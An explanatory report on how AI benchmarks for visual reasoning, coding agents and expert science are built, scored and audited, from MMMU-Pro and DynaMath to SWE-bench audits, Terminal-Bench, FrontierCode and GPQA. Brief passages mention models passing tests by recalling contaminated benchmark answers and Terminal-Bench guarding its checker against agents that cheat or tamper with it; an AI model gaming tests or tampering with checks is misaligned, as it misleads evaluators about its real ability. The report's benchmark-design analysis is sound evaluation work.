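A model can get such a question wrong for different reasons. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a question about the graph of |x − a|, a V whose corner lies at x = a. Suppose the corner is at x = 3 and the question is whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. To work out the answer from the graph, the model has to see where the corner is, know that a function isn't differentiable at a sharp corner, and reason that the graph is straight at x = 0, so the function is differentiable there. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these steps failed, and a model may reach the right answer without using the picture.

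### Answers that need no picture

MMMU is a test with 11,500 questions from university exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. One question shows a political cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, and asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng et al., 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B, a model that can't process images, correctly chose Western farmers. It didn't need the cartoon because it had learned that the Grange was an American farmers' organization from the late 19th century.

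Another question asks for the labels of five stages in a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium. Only one of the four options puts the stages in their biological order from A to E. Llama replied that it didn't see the image, but it chose that option, which was the correct answer.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU without any images, about twice what random guessing would get. Test makers can run a blind test, in which a model answers without the images, and remove the questions it gets right.

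### How MMMU-Pro changed the questions

Yue and colleagues first gave the questions, without their images, to four text-only models. Each model tried every question ten times and had to answer even if it responded that it needed the image. A question counted as solved by a model if more than five of its answers were right, and the team removed every question that at least three models solved.

The repetition guards against luck, since a model guessing at random among four options gets six or more out of ten right only 2% of the time. But the rule is lenient, because a question stays in the test even if two of the models can reliably answer it without the image. The team then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and human reviewers removed 70 that had no clear connection to their images.

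The second step increased the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the results twice. GPT-4o's score then fell from 64.7% to 54.0%.

Some of that fall is simply due to less successful guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance $g$ of guessing correctly, its score is

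$$\text{score} = k + (1-k)\,g$$

Yue and colleagues put $g$ at 24.9% for the original options and 12.8% for the longer lists, some of which have fewer than ten options. GPT-4o's score of 64.7% with the original options implies that it knew 53% of the answers and should have scored 59% with the longer lists. It scored 5 points less, perhaps because it had been ruling out implausible options, which is harder when there are more of them.

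For the third step, people photographed or took screenshots of each question together with its picture, using various fonts and backgrounds. The model gets only this image. GPT-4o lost another 4.3 points, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, lost 14. Most of the models could transcribe the text accurately, and telling them to do so first made little difference, so recognizing the letters wasn't the main problem. This step makes the test harder, but it doesn't block the text-only shortcut, because a model that can read the question in a screenshot can still ignore the figure next to it.

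The official score is the average of the scores on the ten-option and screenshot versions. GPT-4o scored about 52%, compared with 69.1% on the original MMMU.

No human experts took MMMU-Pro. Yue and colleagues estimated human scores from the results of experts who had taken MMMU. If an expert hadn't written out a solution, the team replaced the answer with a random choice from the longer list of options. The estimates range from 73.0% to 85.4% with ten options and from 75.4% to 88.6% with the original options. The team assumed, plausibly, that people would score the same if the questions were shown as screenshots.

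Models have since caught up with these estimates. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.64% as of September 1, 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. Vals AI uses the four-option version, so the comparable GPT-4o score is 64.7%, not 52%. The top six models are within 1.8 points of each other, a gap that could easily be due to chance on a test of about 1,700 questions. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, an undated page that includes newer models, gives 89% for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

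However, the blind test used models from 2024. A model with more knowledge can answer more questions without the pictures, so some of the improvement since then may come from knowledge rather than better vision. Repeating the blind test with current models would show how much.

### Puzzles that need little knowledge

*VisualPuzzles* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025) uses questions designed to require very little knowledge. Many of its 1,168 multiple-choice puzzles come from the logic section of China's civil service exam. To check the design, the researchers had GPT-4o list the knowledge needed for 50 questions from MMMU and 50 from VisualPuzzles. The average was 3.9 items per question for MMMU and 1.1 for VisualPuzzles. Many models knew more than 90% of what the puzzles required, so something other than missing knowledge must usually have caused their wrong answers.

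Seventy college-level volunteers each solved a random selection of the puzzles, taking 78 seconds per puzzle on average. The table compares them with o4-mini, the best model in the April 2025 paper.

| Type of reasoning | Median person | 5th percentile of people | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 88.0% | 68.1% | 65.3% |
| Analogical | 66.0% | 25.0% | 68.7% |
| Deductive | 80.0% | 37.0% | 75.5% |
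| Inductive | 50.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| Spatial | 90.0% | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| Overall | 75.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |

In analogical reasoning, o4-mini beat the median person, and it fell below the 5th percentile only in algorithmic and spatial reasoning. These results contradict Song and colleagues' claim that models do worse than even the weakest people across the categories. Spatial reasoning is a real weakness, since o4-mini scored half as much as the median person. The percentiles for single categories are rough, though. The 5th percentile for inductive puzzles was 0% even though each question had four options, which suggests that some people saw only a handful of these puzzles.

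These scores are for models from early 2025 and shouldn't be taken as evidence about current ones. Early scores on ZeroBench are even less informative. Its questions were chosen because models of early 2025 had failed them, so, as with Dynabench, those models' low scores are partly a result of the selection. The test is more useful for measuring later models.

BabyVision requires even less knowledge than VisualPuzzles. Its 388 questions cover skills that Chen, Xie and colleagues found in children's textbooks and tests of visual development, such as spotting the odd shape out, following a line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks and continuing a pattern. Two experts had to agree on the answer to each question.

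Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree took the full BabyVision test and averaged 94.1%. In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On Vals AI's version of MMMU-Pro, the same three models all score between 83% and 88%, so BabyVision evidently measures something that MMMU-Pro largely does not.

The researchers also gave a 20-question version to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 points, or four questions, behind the six-year-olds. Because the gap is only a few questions and all the children came from one school, the ages are at best a rough guide. The adult comparison is much stronger, but it predates the models released since January 2026, so it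 doesn't show whether the gap still exists.

### One question, ten pictures

DynaMath tests whether a model that solves a problem can still solve it after a small change. It has 501 Python programs, each for one "seed" question. Each program picks random values, draws the matching figure and calculates the answer. Depending on the question, it may change the numbers, the type of function, the colors or the layout of a network. In 31 of the programs, the picture stays the same and only the text changes.

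Zou and colleagues generated ten variants of each seed question and calculated two scores. If $c_{ij}$ is 1 when a model correctly answers variant $j$ of seed $i$ and 0 otherwise, then with $N$ seeds and $M$ variants of each,

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_{ij}, \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, c_{ij}$$

The first is ordinary accuracy. The second, worst-case accuracy, gives credit for a seed only if the model gets every variant right.

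Suppose a test has five seeds with ten variants each. One model gets nine variants of every seed right, so its average accuracy is 45 out of 50, or 90%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0% because it misses a variant of every seed. Another model gets every variant of four seeds right and half the variants of the fifth, so its average is also 90%, but its worst-case accuracy is 80%. A user could learn to avoid the second model's one weak topic, but the first model might fail on any topic.

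In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 64.8%, but its worst-case accuracy was 35.3%. It got every variant right for about a third of the seeds and about 46% of the variants right for the rest. On graph theory, it averaged 69.4%, with a worst-case accuracy of 27.1%.

GPT-4o got eight of the ten variants of the |x − a| question wrong. It kept placing the corner at x = 0 even when the graph showed it elsewhere. A model that ignored the picture and recalled the usual textbook graph would make the same mistake. These errors weren't just random variation between runs. Across the test, GPT-4o gave the same answer 94% of the time when the researchers repeated a question, and on 21.8% of the seeds it could solve some variants but consistently failed others.

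Worst-case accuracy gets more demanding as variants are added. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each variant would have a worst-case accuracy of 35% with ten variants and 12% with 20, so scores are comparable only if the number of variants is the same. People also make mistakes, and someone who solves 95% of variants would get all ten right only 60% of the time. The 20 students who provided DynaMath's human baseline averaged 77.3%, but the researchers generated only two variants per seed for them, so there is no comparable worst-case score for people.

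The only later score I can report is secondhand. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Qwen3.6 Plus at 88.0% in April 2026, but doesn't specify whether this is average or worst-case accuracy. Either would be above the students' score, but 88% would be far more impressive as worst-case accuracy. About 30% of DynaMath's seeds also have only 10 to 100 possible variants, so a developer with the programs could train on all of them.

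### New questions from new papers

DynaMath varies a fixed set of problems, whereas *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) takes new images from newly posted research papers. An automated process first extracts the figures, captions and tables from each paper. GPT-4o then writes a detailed description of each figure and uses the figure and description to write questions and answers. For a table, it receives an image and the underlying text.

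Llama 3.1 70B then tries each question several times without the picture, and the software removes the questions that Llama consistently gets right. This eliminates about 30% of the questions, so even a model told to write questions about a picture often writes ones that don't require it. Next, Claude Sonnet looks at the picture and accepts or rejects GPT-4o's answer. A manual check of a sample found that this step cut the share of wrong answers by 38.5% and removed about 6% of the valid questions.

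The first edition had 16,328 questions from 250 papers. To see how much the remaining errors mattered, the researchers checked 1,000 questions by hand. Models' scores on the checked questions differed from their scores on the full set by just over 2 points on average.

To avoid retesting every old model on each new edition, Shabtay and colleagues estimate the missing scores with the Rasch model, a method from educational testing. It gives each AI model $i$ a skill $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$, and assumes that

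$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

A model with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a question of difficulty 0, but only a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The researchers test all new models and three to five old ones on the new edition, which is enough to estimate how hard its questions are. They choose old models likely to get about half of the questions at a given difficulty right, because results from a model that solves all or none of them provide little information about difficulty. They can then use these difficulty estimates to calculate how the other old models would probably have done.

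This makes it much cheaper to compare models over time. In trials on four editions, the estimates were fairly accurate overall but less reliable for individual scientific fields. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's skill. If a model's earlier score was inflated because it had seen the questions, its estimated score on the new edition will also be too high.

Claude Sonnet led the first edition of LiveXiv with 75.4% on figures and 83.5% on tables, ahead of Qwen2-VL with 66.6% and 62.1%. But Claude had also filtered the questions, so the test left out many on which it disagreed with the answer key. Shabtay and colleagues swapped the roles of Claude and GPT-4o and found the ranking stayed the same. This check only partly addresses the problem, because Claude helped make both versions. The scores are also from 2024, so LiveXiv is more useful here as an example of benchmark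 design than as evidence about current models.

### Seeing or reasoning?

The most direct evidence on why models fail comes from reading their worked answers. Zou and colleagues did this for 169 questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong. They attributed 33.1% of the errors to misreading the figure, 26.6% to reasoning, 18.9% to calculation and 17.8% to hallucination (making something up). Missing knowledge accounted for less than 4%.

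The boundary between these categories is unclear. Inventing a detail that isn't in the figure could count as a visual error, which would raise the share of such errors to as much as half. The analysis also covers only one model, from 2024, on a test that leans towards mathematics.

BabyVision (Chen, Xie et al.) argues that models fail because they turn pictures into words. In one puzzle, three tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to colored trash bins. A person would follow each line with a finger. Gemini 3 Pro Preview instead described each line's path in words, switched lines at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

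If the need for words were the main obstacle, models should do better when they can draw the answer. The researchers tested this with three image-generating models on a 280-question version of the test. The best, NanoBanana-Pro, scored 18.3%, and all three scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answering in words, had solved 30% of the mazes. The paper describes the drawing results as promising, especially for following lines, but its own numbers don't support that. The experiment doesn't confirm the researchers' explanation, though it doesn't refute it either, because the models and the scoring differed between the two versions.

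Extra reasoning also helped little in some of these tests. On BabyVision, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 22.2% and the ordinary version 19.5%. On VisualPuzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 48% with or without extended reasoning. The models may have already missed a visual detail they needed, which longer reasoning wouldn't fix. However, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, beat GPT-4o on VisualPuzzles by 10 points, so weak reasoning was part of the problem for at least some models.

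A cleaner way to separate seeing from reasoning would be to give a model the same puzzle once as a picture and once as an exact text description. If it solved only the text version, the difficulty would lie in seeing. MMMU-Pro's screenshots do this only partly, because they change how the model receives the question but the figure is a picture in both conditions.

LiveXiv's tables come closer. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers using the text of each table, but scored 54.5% when it later took the test using only the image. Poor reading of the image could explain the low score. But writing a question around a known answer is also easier than solving one, and the test asked for a letter straight away, with no working. Across all models, scores were lowest on arithmetic questions about tables, at 36%, which suggests that the lack of working mattered.

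Newer tests use the kinds of images people deal with at work, which makes it harder to tell whether a model misread an image or lacked the knowledge to interpret it. Artificial Analysis now runs one test on scientific images and another on documents such as architectural drawings and clinical scans. Surge AI, a data company, uses specialist charts in its Chartography test, such as the survival curves in medical studies. Surge AI lists Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3%. These models are much newer than those in the VisualPuzzles and BabyVision papers, but they still get more than a quarter of the test wrong. A person with good eyesight would also struggle with a survival curve if they had never seen one before.

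## How is an AI agent's coding tested, and why were two leading tests found faulty?

Code is easier to grade than an answer about a chart, because a test maker can run it. The best-known coding benchmarks ask an AI agent to fix a fault reported in a real software project, then run tests on the changed code. In 2026, OpenAI audited two of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and stopped recommending them.

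### One task, from report to score

*SWE-bench* (2023), whose design later tests followed, has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code and report faults. Each task pairs a fault report with the pull request that fixed the fault. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers, the people responsible for the code, review and then merge or reject.

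One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. According to the report, Django accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. Django checks names against a pattern that ends in the symbol `$`. In Python, `$` matches both the end of the text and the position just before a final line break, so names with the extra line break pass the check. The official fix replaced `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only the very end.

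The harness restores the project to its state just before the fix and gives the agent the old code and the text of the report. The agent can search files, run commands and edit the code. It then submits a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add.

The harness then runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. In the Django task, such a test would submit a name ending in a line break and check that Django refuses it. The second group passes both before and after the official fix. One of these tests might check that Django still accepts ordinary names. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. A patch that made Django refuse all names would pass the first group but fail the second.

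Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. Some tasks were unfair because their reports were vague or their tests rejected valid fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and published a selection of 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

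### How a test can reject a correct patch

Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The official fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports at the top. The name doesn't appear in the user's report, so an agent can fix the diagrams, call its own function something else, and fail because the test file doesn't load.

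OpenAI calls this a narrow test. A wide test checks for behavior that the task description doesn't mention. In SymPy, a mathematics library, a function that solves equations of the form $x^n = a \pmod p$ missed the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. The task describes only this fault, but the original pull request fixed three faults, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

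Both tests worked for the maintainers, who wrote them to check their own change and knew what they had named their functions. The tests began causing problems when benchmark makers used them to judge other people's solutions.

OpenAI's audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other problems.

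### Why 59.4% isn't the error rate

The 59.4% fault rate applies to the tasks OpenAI selected, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct patches cause such failures.

Suppose 100 of 500 tasks are faulty, and a model fails 80% of the faulty tasks and 15% of the sound ones. It then fails 80 faulty tasks and 60 sound ones. An auditor who looks only at the failures would find faults in 80 of 140, or 57%, although only 20% of the whole set is faulty.

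The audit shows that at least 16.4% of the full 500 tasks are faulty. It found 82 faulty tasks, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may contain more. One would also expect to find the opposite fault, tests so lenient that they accept incomplete work, among those 362, since a model rarely fails such a task. Estimating the overall rate would require drawing tasks at random, or at least including a random sample of the ones that o3 solved.

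Even the minimum of 82 tasks affects how to interpret scores near the top. If no fair attempt could solve them, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. This ceiling is approximate, because OpenAI describes the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model may sometimes guess what a narrow test requires.

A model can also pass a test because it learned the requirements during training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task's report doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had probably added this setting around version 4.1. The model may have learned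 this from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark, but either source would give it the same advantage.

To look for more direct signs of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official fixes. Given only the ID of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash described both the fault and the change from `$` to `\Z`. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed parts of them, although a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

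This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also claims that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. That is plausible for the last few points of improvement, but the audit doesn't estimate how much exposure added, and exposure can hardly explain most of the rise from 1.96%. OpenAI competes with the companies whose scores it questioned, but it found the same problem in its own model, and anyone can look up the faulty tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that independently runs the test on 484 of the tasks, labels it "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

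### The replacement had faults too

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks also come from the history of real projects, but they take longer, and OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination when it checked. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI also audited this benchmark and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and failed attempts for the public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. In the second, five software engineers judged every task and found 249 broken. Based on these reviews, OpenAI estimates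 that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

These percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the 59.4%. Across each full test, at least 16.4% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 27–34% in SWE-bench Pro are known to be broken. But the engineers never reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. If 10% of those were also broken, the engineers' total would rise to about 40%.

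The engineers formed an opinion of each task before they saw the automated analysis, but they could then use it as context. Their agreement with the agents is therefore reassuring but not fully independent. The two reviews also differed on what was wrong. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Lenient tests partly explain how a model could score 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken. That score means it passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. About 69 of the broken tasks had lenient tests as their main fault. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions. It may have guessed what the tests required from the conventions in the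 surrounding code, or remembered the original change.

Some of the rise in scores was real, though. Models passed about 417 more tasks than before, and even if those included all 249 broken tasks, at least 168 were tasks the engineers hadn't found broken. SWE-bench Pro could therefore still show that models had improved, but not by how much. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and asked experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models.

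### Tasks with dates

The public tasks in both benchmarks stayed the same while developers trained models on newer copies of the web. LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming contests, records when each problem appeared, so a tester can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. LiveCodeBench reported in 2024 that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems from the contest site LeetCode that appeared from September 2023 onward than on earlier ones, a sign that the models had trained on the earlier problems.

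A lower score on newer problems doesn't by itself show contamination, because the newer problems may be harder. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks from before its training cutoff and 45 of 100 from after it. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 15-point fall is just large enough to be statistically significant. But if another model, whose cutoff precedes both groups, falls from 50% to 40%, the newer tasks are probably harder. Contamination might then account for only about 5 points of the fall, far too few to distinguish from chance.

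SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench use tasks with known dates from whole software projects. Their software searches GitHub for recent pull requests that resolve a reported issue and include tests. It then has to run the version of the project from before the fix, which is difficult because each project needs particular versions of other software. In SWE-bench-Live, an AI agent reads the project's documentation, tries installation commands, and responds to errors until the tests run. In SWE-rebench, a language model works out the installation steps from the project's files.

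Next, the software runs the tests once without the official fix and once with it, and keeps the task if at least one test changes from failing to passing. Because people don't have to prepare each task by hand, the method can produce many tasks. SWE-bench-Live started with 1,319, and SWE-rebench's first collection had more than 21,000.

But this check shows only that the official fix passes, not that a different correct fix would, so the Pylint task with its hidden function name would pass the check. SWE-rebench uses a language model trained on the engineers' ratings from SWE-bench Verified to try to catch such tasks. Those engineers had let at least 82 faulty tasks through, so their ratings are an imperfect guide. Fresh tasks reduce contamination, but they can still have the kinds of faulty tests found in OpenAI's audits.

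### Judging the final state

Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, began in 2025 with 80 tasks written for the benchmark, so it doesn't depend on tests that maintainers wrote for another purpose. The agent types instructions at a command line inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, tests then check the container's final state. The agent can use any method to reach that state.

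Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a post by the company that sells the coding agent Devin, quotes the instructions for one task. The agent must write a faster replacement for the part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, that checks whether two networks have the same structure. A hidden checker first compares the new code's results with the original library's, including for empty networks and networks with isolated points. It then times the code on pairs of networks with 300 points each. The code must average at least 5,000 times the speed of NetworkX.

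The instructions state what the checker will measure and which function it will call, so an agent can't fail for choosing the wrong function name. But this means the agent doesn't have to work out what the user wants, which is often a large part of a programmer's job.

Before accepting a task, the Terminal-Bench team tries it with a frontier agent, a known correct solution, and an agent whose job is to cheat. For version 3.0, the team also moved the checking into a second container, so the agent can't tamper with the checker. It keeps the agent's output files and can regrade them if it later fixes a faulty test.

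Agents can use the internet but are told not to look for solutions to the task. The team describes this instruction as surprisingly effective. However, the team later removed two tasks because solutions had become public, so the instruction isn't enough on its own.

Version 3.0 had 74 tasks in seven fields, with outputs ranging from databases to musical scores. In the team's own runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%, a difference too small on 74 tasks to show which model is better. Each model ran in its developer's coding software, which also affects the results. Fable 5 had scored 83.8% on version 2.1.

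Terminal-Bench's team removed eight tasks and repaired 19 for version 4.0. Two of the eight had saturated, by which the team means that even the smaller models in every leading family solved them in all five attempts. Two others triggered refusals, and two had unresolved faults. The removals left 66 of the original 74 tasks, which matches the number in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Experts had reviewed all 74, yet the team had to remove or repair more than a third of them. The faults it repaired weren't necessarily as serious as those in SWE-bench Pro, but they suggest that even carefully written tasks need maintenance.

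The team also gave every task an eight-hour limit, because some agents had failed when they ran out of time under shorter limits. The team's version numbers now show how a change affects old results. If the task or the agent's environment changes, the team has to run the agents again. If only the checker changes, the team can regrade the saved files. Changes to the documentation don't affect the results.

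Scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 aren't directly comparable. Removing two tasks that every model solves, for example, would lower a model's score from 25 of 74 (34%) to 23 of 72 (32%), while the longer time limit would raise scores. The team ran the 4.0 leaderboard with grants from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the test still leaves "lots of room to improve". With 66 tasks, the standard error of a score can be as large as 6 percentage points. Snorkel AI's published margins reflect only the variation between runs, so they understate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

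### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Working code can still be bad. It may duplicate a function the project already has, change files unrelated to the request, or fix a bug in one place and leave the same bug in another. A maintainer would probably object to all of these, but tests of the program's behavior may not detect them.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe Cognition's attempt to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the patch. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a failure would stop the maintainer from merging the patch. Others cover matters such as readability, which would normally lower the grade but not stop the merge. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $r_i$ is 1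 when the patch meets it and 0 otherwise, the score works roughly like this:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any blocking criterion fails} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the blocking criteria have a total weight of 6 and the others a total of 4. A patch that meets all the blocking criteria and a quarter of the rest, by weight, scores 70%, but one that fails a single blocking criterion scores zero, even if it meets everything else.

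Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. A language model judges code quality, and other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much. The harness also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code doesn't detect the fault.

Cognition addresses the `get_annotation` problem with a tool that uses a language model to adapt the tests to the agent's code, for instance by changing a function name. This makes grading fairer to unusual solutions, but if the model changes too much, it could turn a failed test into a passed one. To find such errors, task authors try to get a good score with deliberately bad patches, and then check that a valid alternative to the official solution passes.

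Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad patches that pass) than SWE-bench Pro, and in another that it has 81% fewer grading errors of all kinds than other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't determine which claim is right because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI gives the next version a verdict of "Not enough info".

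FrontierCode 2.0 followed on October 27, 2026, with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a report describes a fault in one part of the code and a closely related part has the same fault, the agent should fix both. Cognition's staff also corrected more of the original projects' work. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and in one case the staff's audit found a security hole in the merged change.

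Cognition ran the models itself and reports each one at its best reasoning setting.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the first and last of these models grew from about 10 points to 28. Cognition presents this as a strength, and the wider gap does make the models easier to rank. But it doesn't show that the ranking matches what maintainers want, since a flawed rubric that happened to suit the way some models code could also spread out the scores.

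Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% also isn't the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. If its passing patches met 80% of the rubric on average, about 57% of its patches would have passed. The highest score may have changed since October. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that two newer models are within half a point of each other on FrontierCode 2.0, but gives neither model's score.

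### Tests against human review

Lu and colleagues cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, that models with high benchmark scores often write patches that maintainers wouldn't accept. In METR's study, published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed patches by AI agents and would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the tests. Reviewers are strict with people too, so METR also had them review human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and adjusted its estimate for the ones they rejected.

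On that evidence, a model that passes 80% of the tests might produce a patch worth merging about 40% of the time. We would need new data to apply this estimate to current models, because the patches came from models released between 2024 and late 2025. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets the maintainer's comments on a faulty patch, fixes it and resubmits it.

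The same objection applies to FrontierCode's blocking criteria. One task asks the agent to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, for all warning messages in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long message and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output is correct, but if someone later sends warnings to a file instead of the screen, only the first line of each long message will go there. The maintainer was right to object, but the patch scores zero, the same as one that doesn't work, even though fixing it would take a minute or two. A zero is reasonable if nobody will review the code, but too harsh if the agent works alongside a programmer.

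Users may also care about different things from maintainers. Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities built a test from 26,314 real sessions in which people used coding agents. Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports that they turned these into 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria, about 8.5 per task. The graders tried each modified program in a browser and read its code, and a separate check looked for features that appeared to work but did nothing. GPT-6 Astra, the best of ten models, met 69.9% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 26.4% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 came second, with 66.1% and 18.3%.

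If failures were spread independently over the criteria, Astra would have completed only about 5% of the tasks. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain tasks. It completed 41% of the tasks that needed a local change, often based on an image or recording, but only 17.9% of those that needed coordinated changes across a whole project.

The team biased the sample on purpose, as OpenAI did in its first audit, by looking for sessions in which users had struggled. These users had, for example, reworded a request several times or undone the agent's changes by hand. The 26.4% therefore applies to requests that had given earlier agents trouble, and Astra's success rate on everyday requests is probably higher.

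## How are models tested on expert scientific questions with known answers?

Most tests of expert science use questions with one short answer, such as a number, a formula or a lettered option. This makes grading easy and avoids the difficulty of coding tasks, which can have many correct solutions. But the answer key is hard to write, because few people can tell whether an answer at this level is right, and even they make mistakes.

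### GPQA and the limits of web search

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to labindex, a website that describes AI benchmarks, it was designed to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. This required questions whose answers a clever person outside the field couldn't simply look up.

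Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field tried to answer them. So did highly skilled people from outside the field, who could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the experts scored 65% and the outsiders 34%. Random guessing would get 25%, so by the guessing formula from the discussion of MMMU-Pro, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%.

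Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert reviewers generally answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. The experts scored about 81% on Diamond. The GPQA paper notes that this figure is biased upward, because the questions were chosen partly by how the same experts had done. People often compare models' Diamond scores with the experts' 65%, which is their score on the full set.

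GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out. By April 2026, Doroshenko listed GPT-5.5 at 93.6% on GPQA. The highest Diamond score listed by labindex is 94.3%. Labindex also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the ceiling is about 95%, because 5–10% of the questions are invalid.

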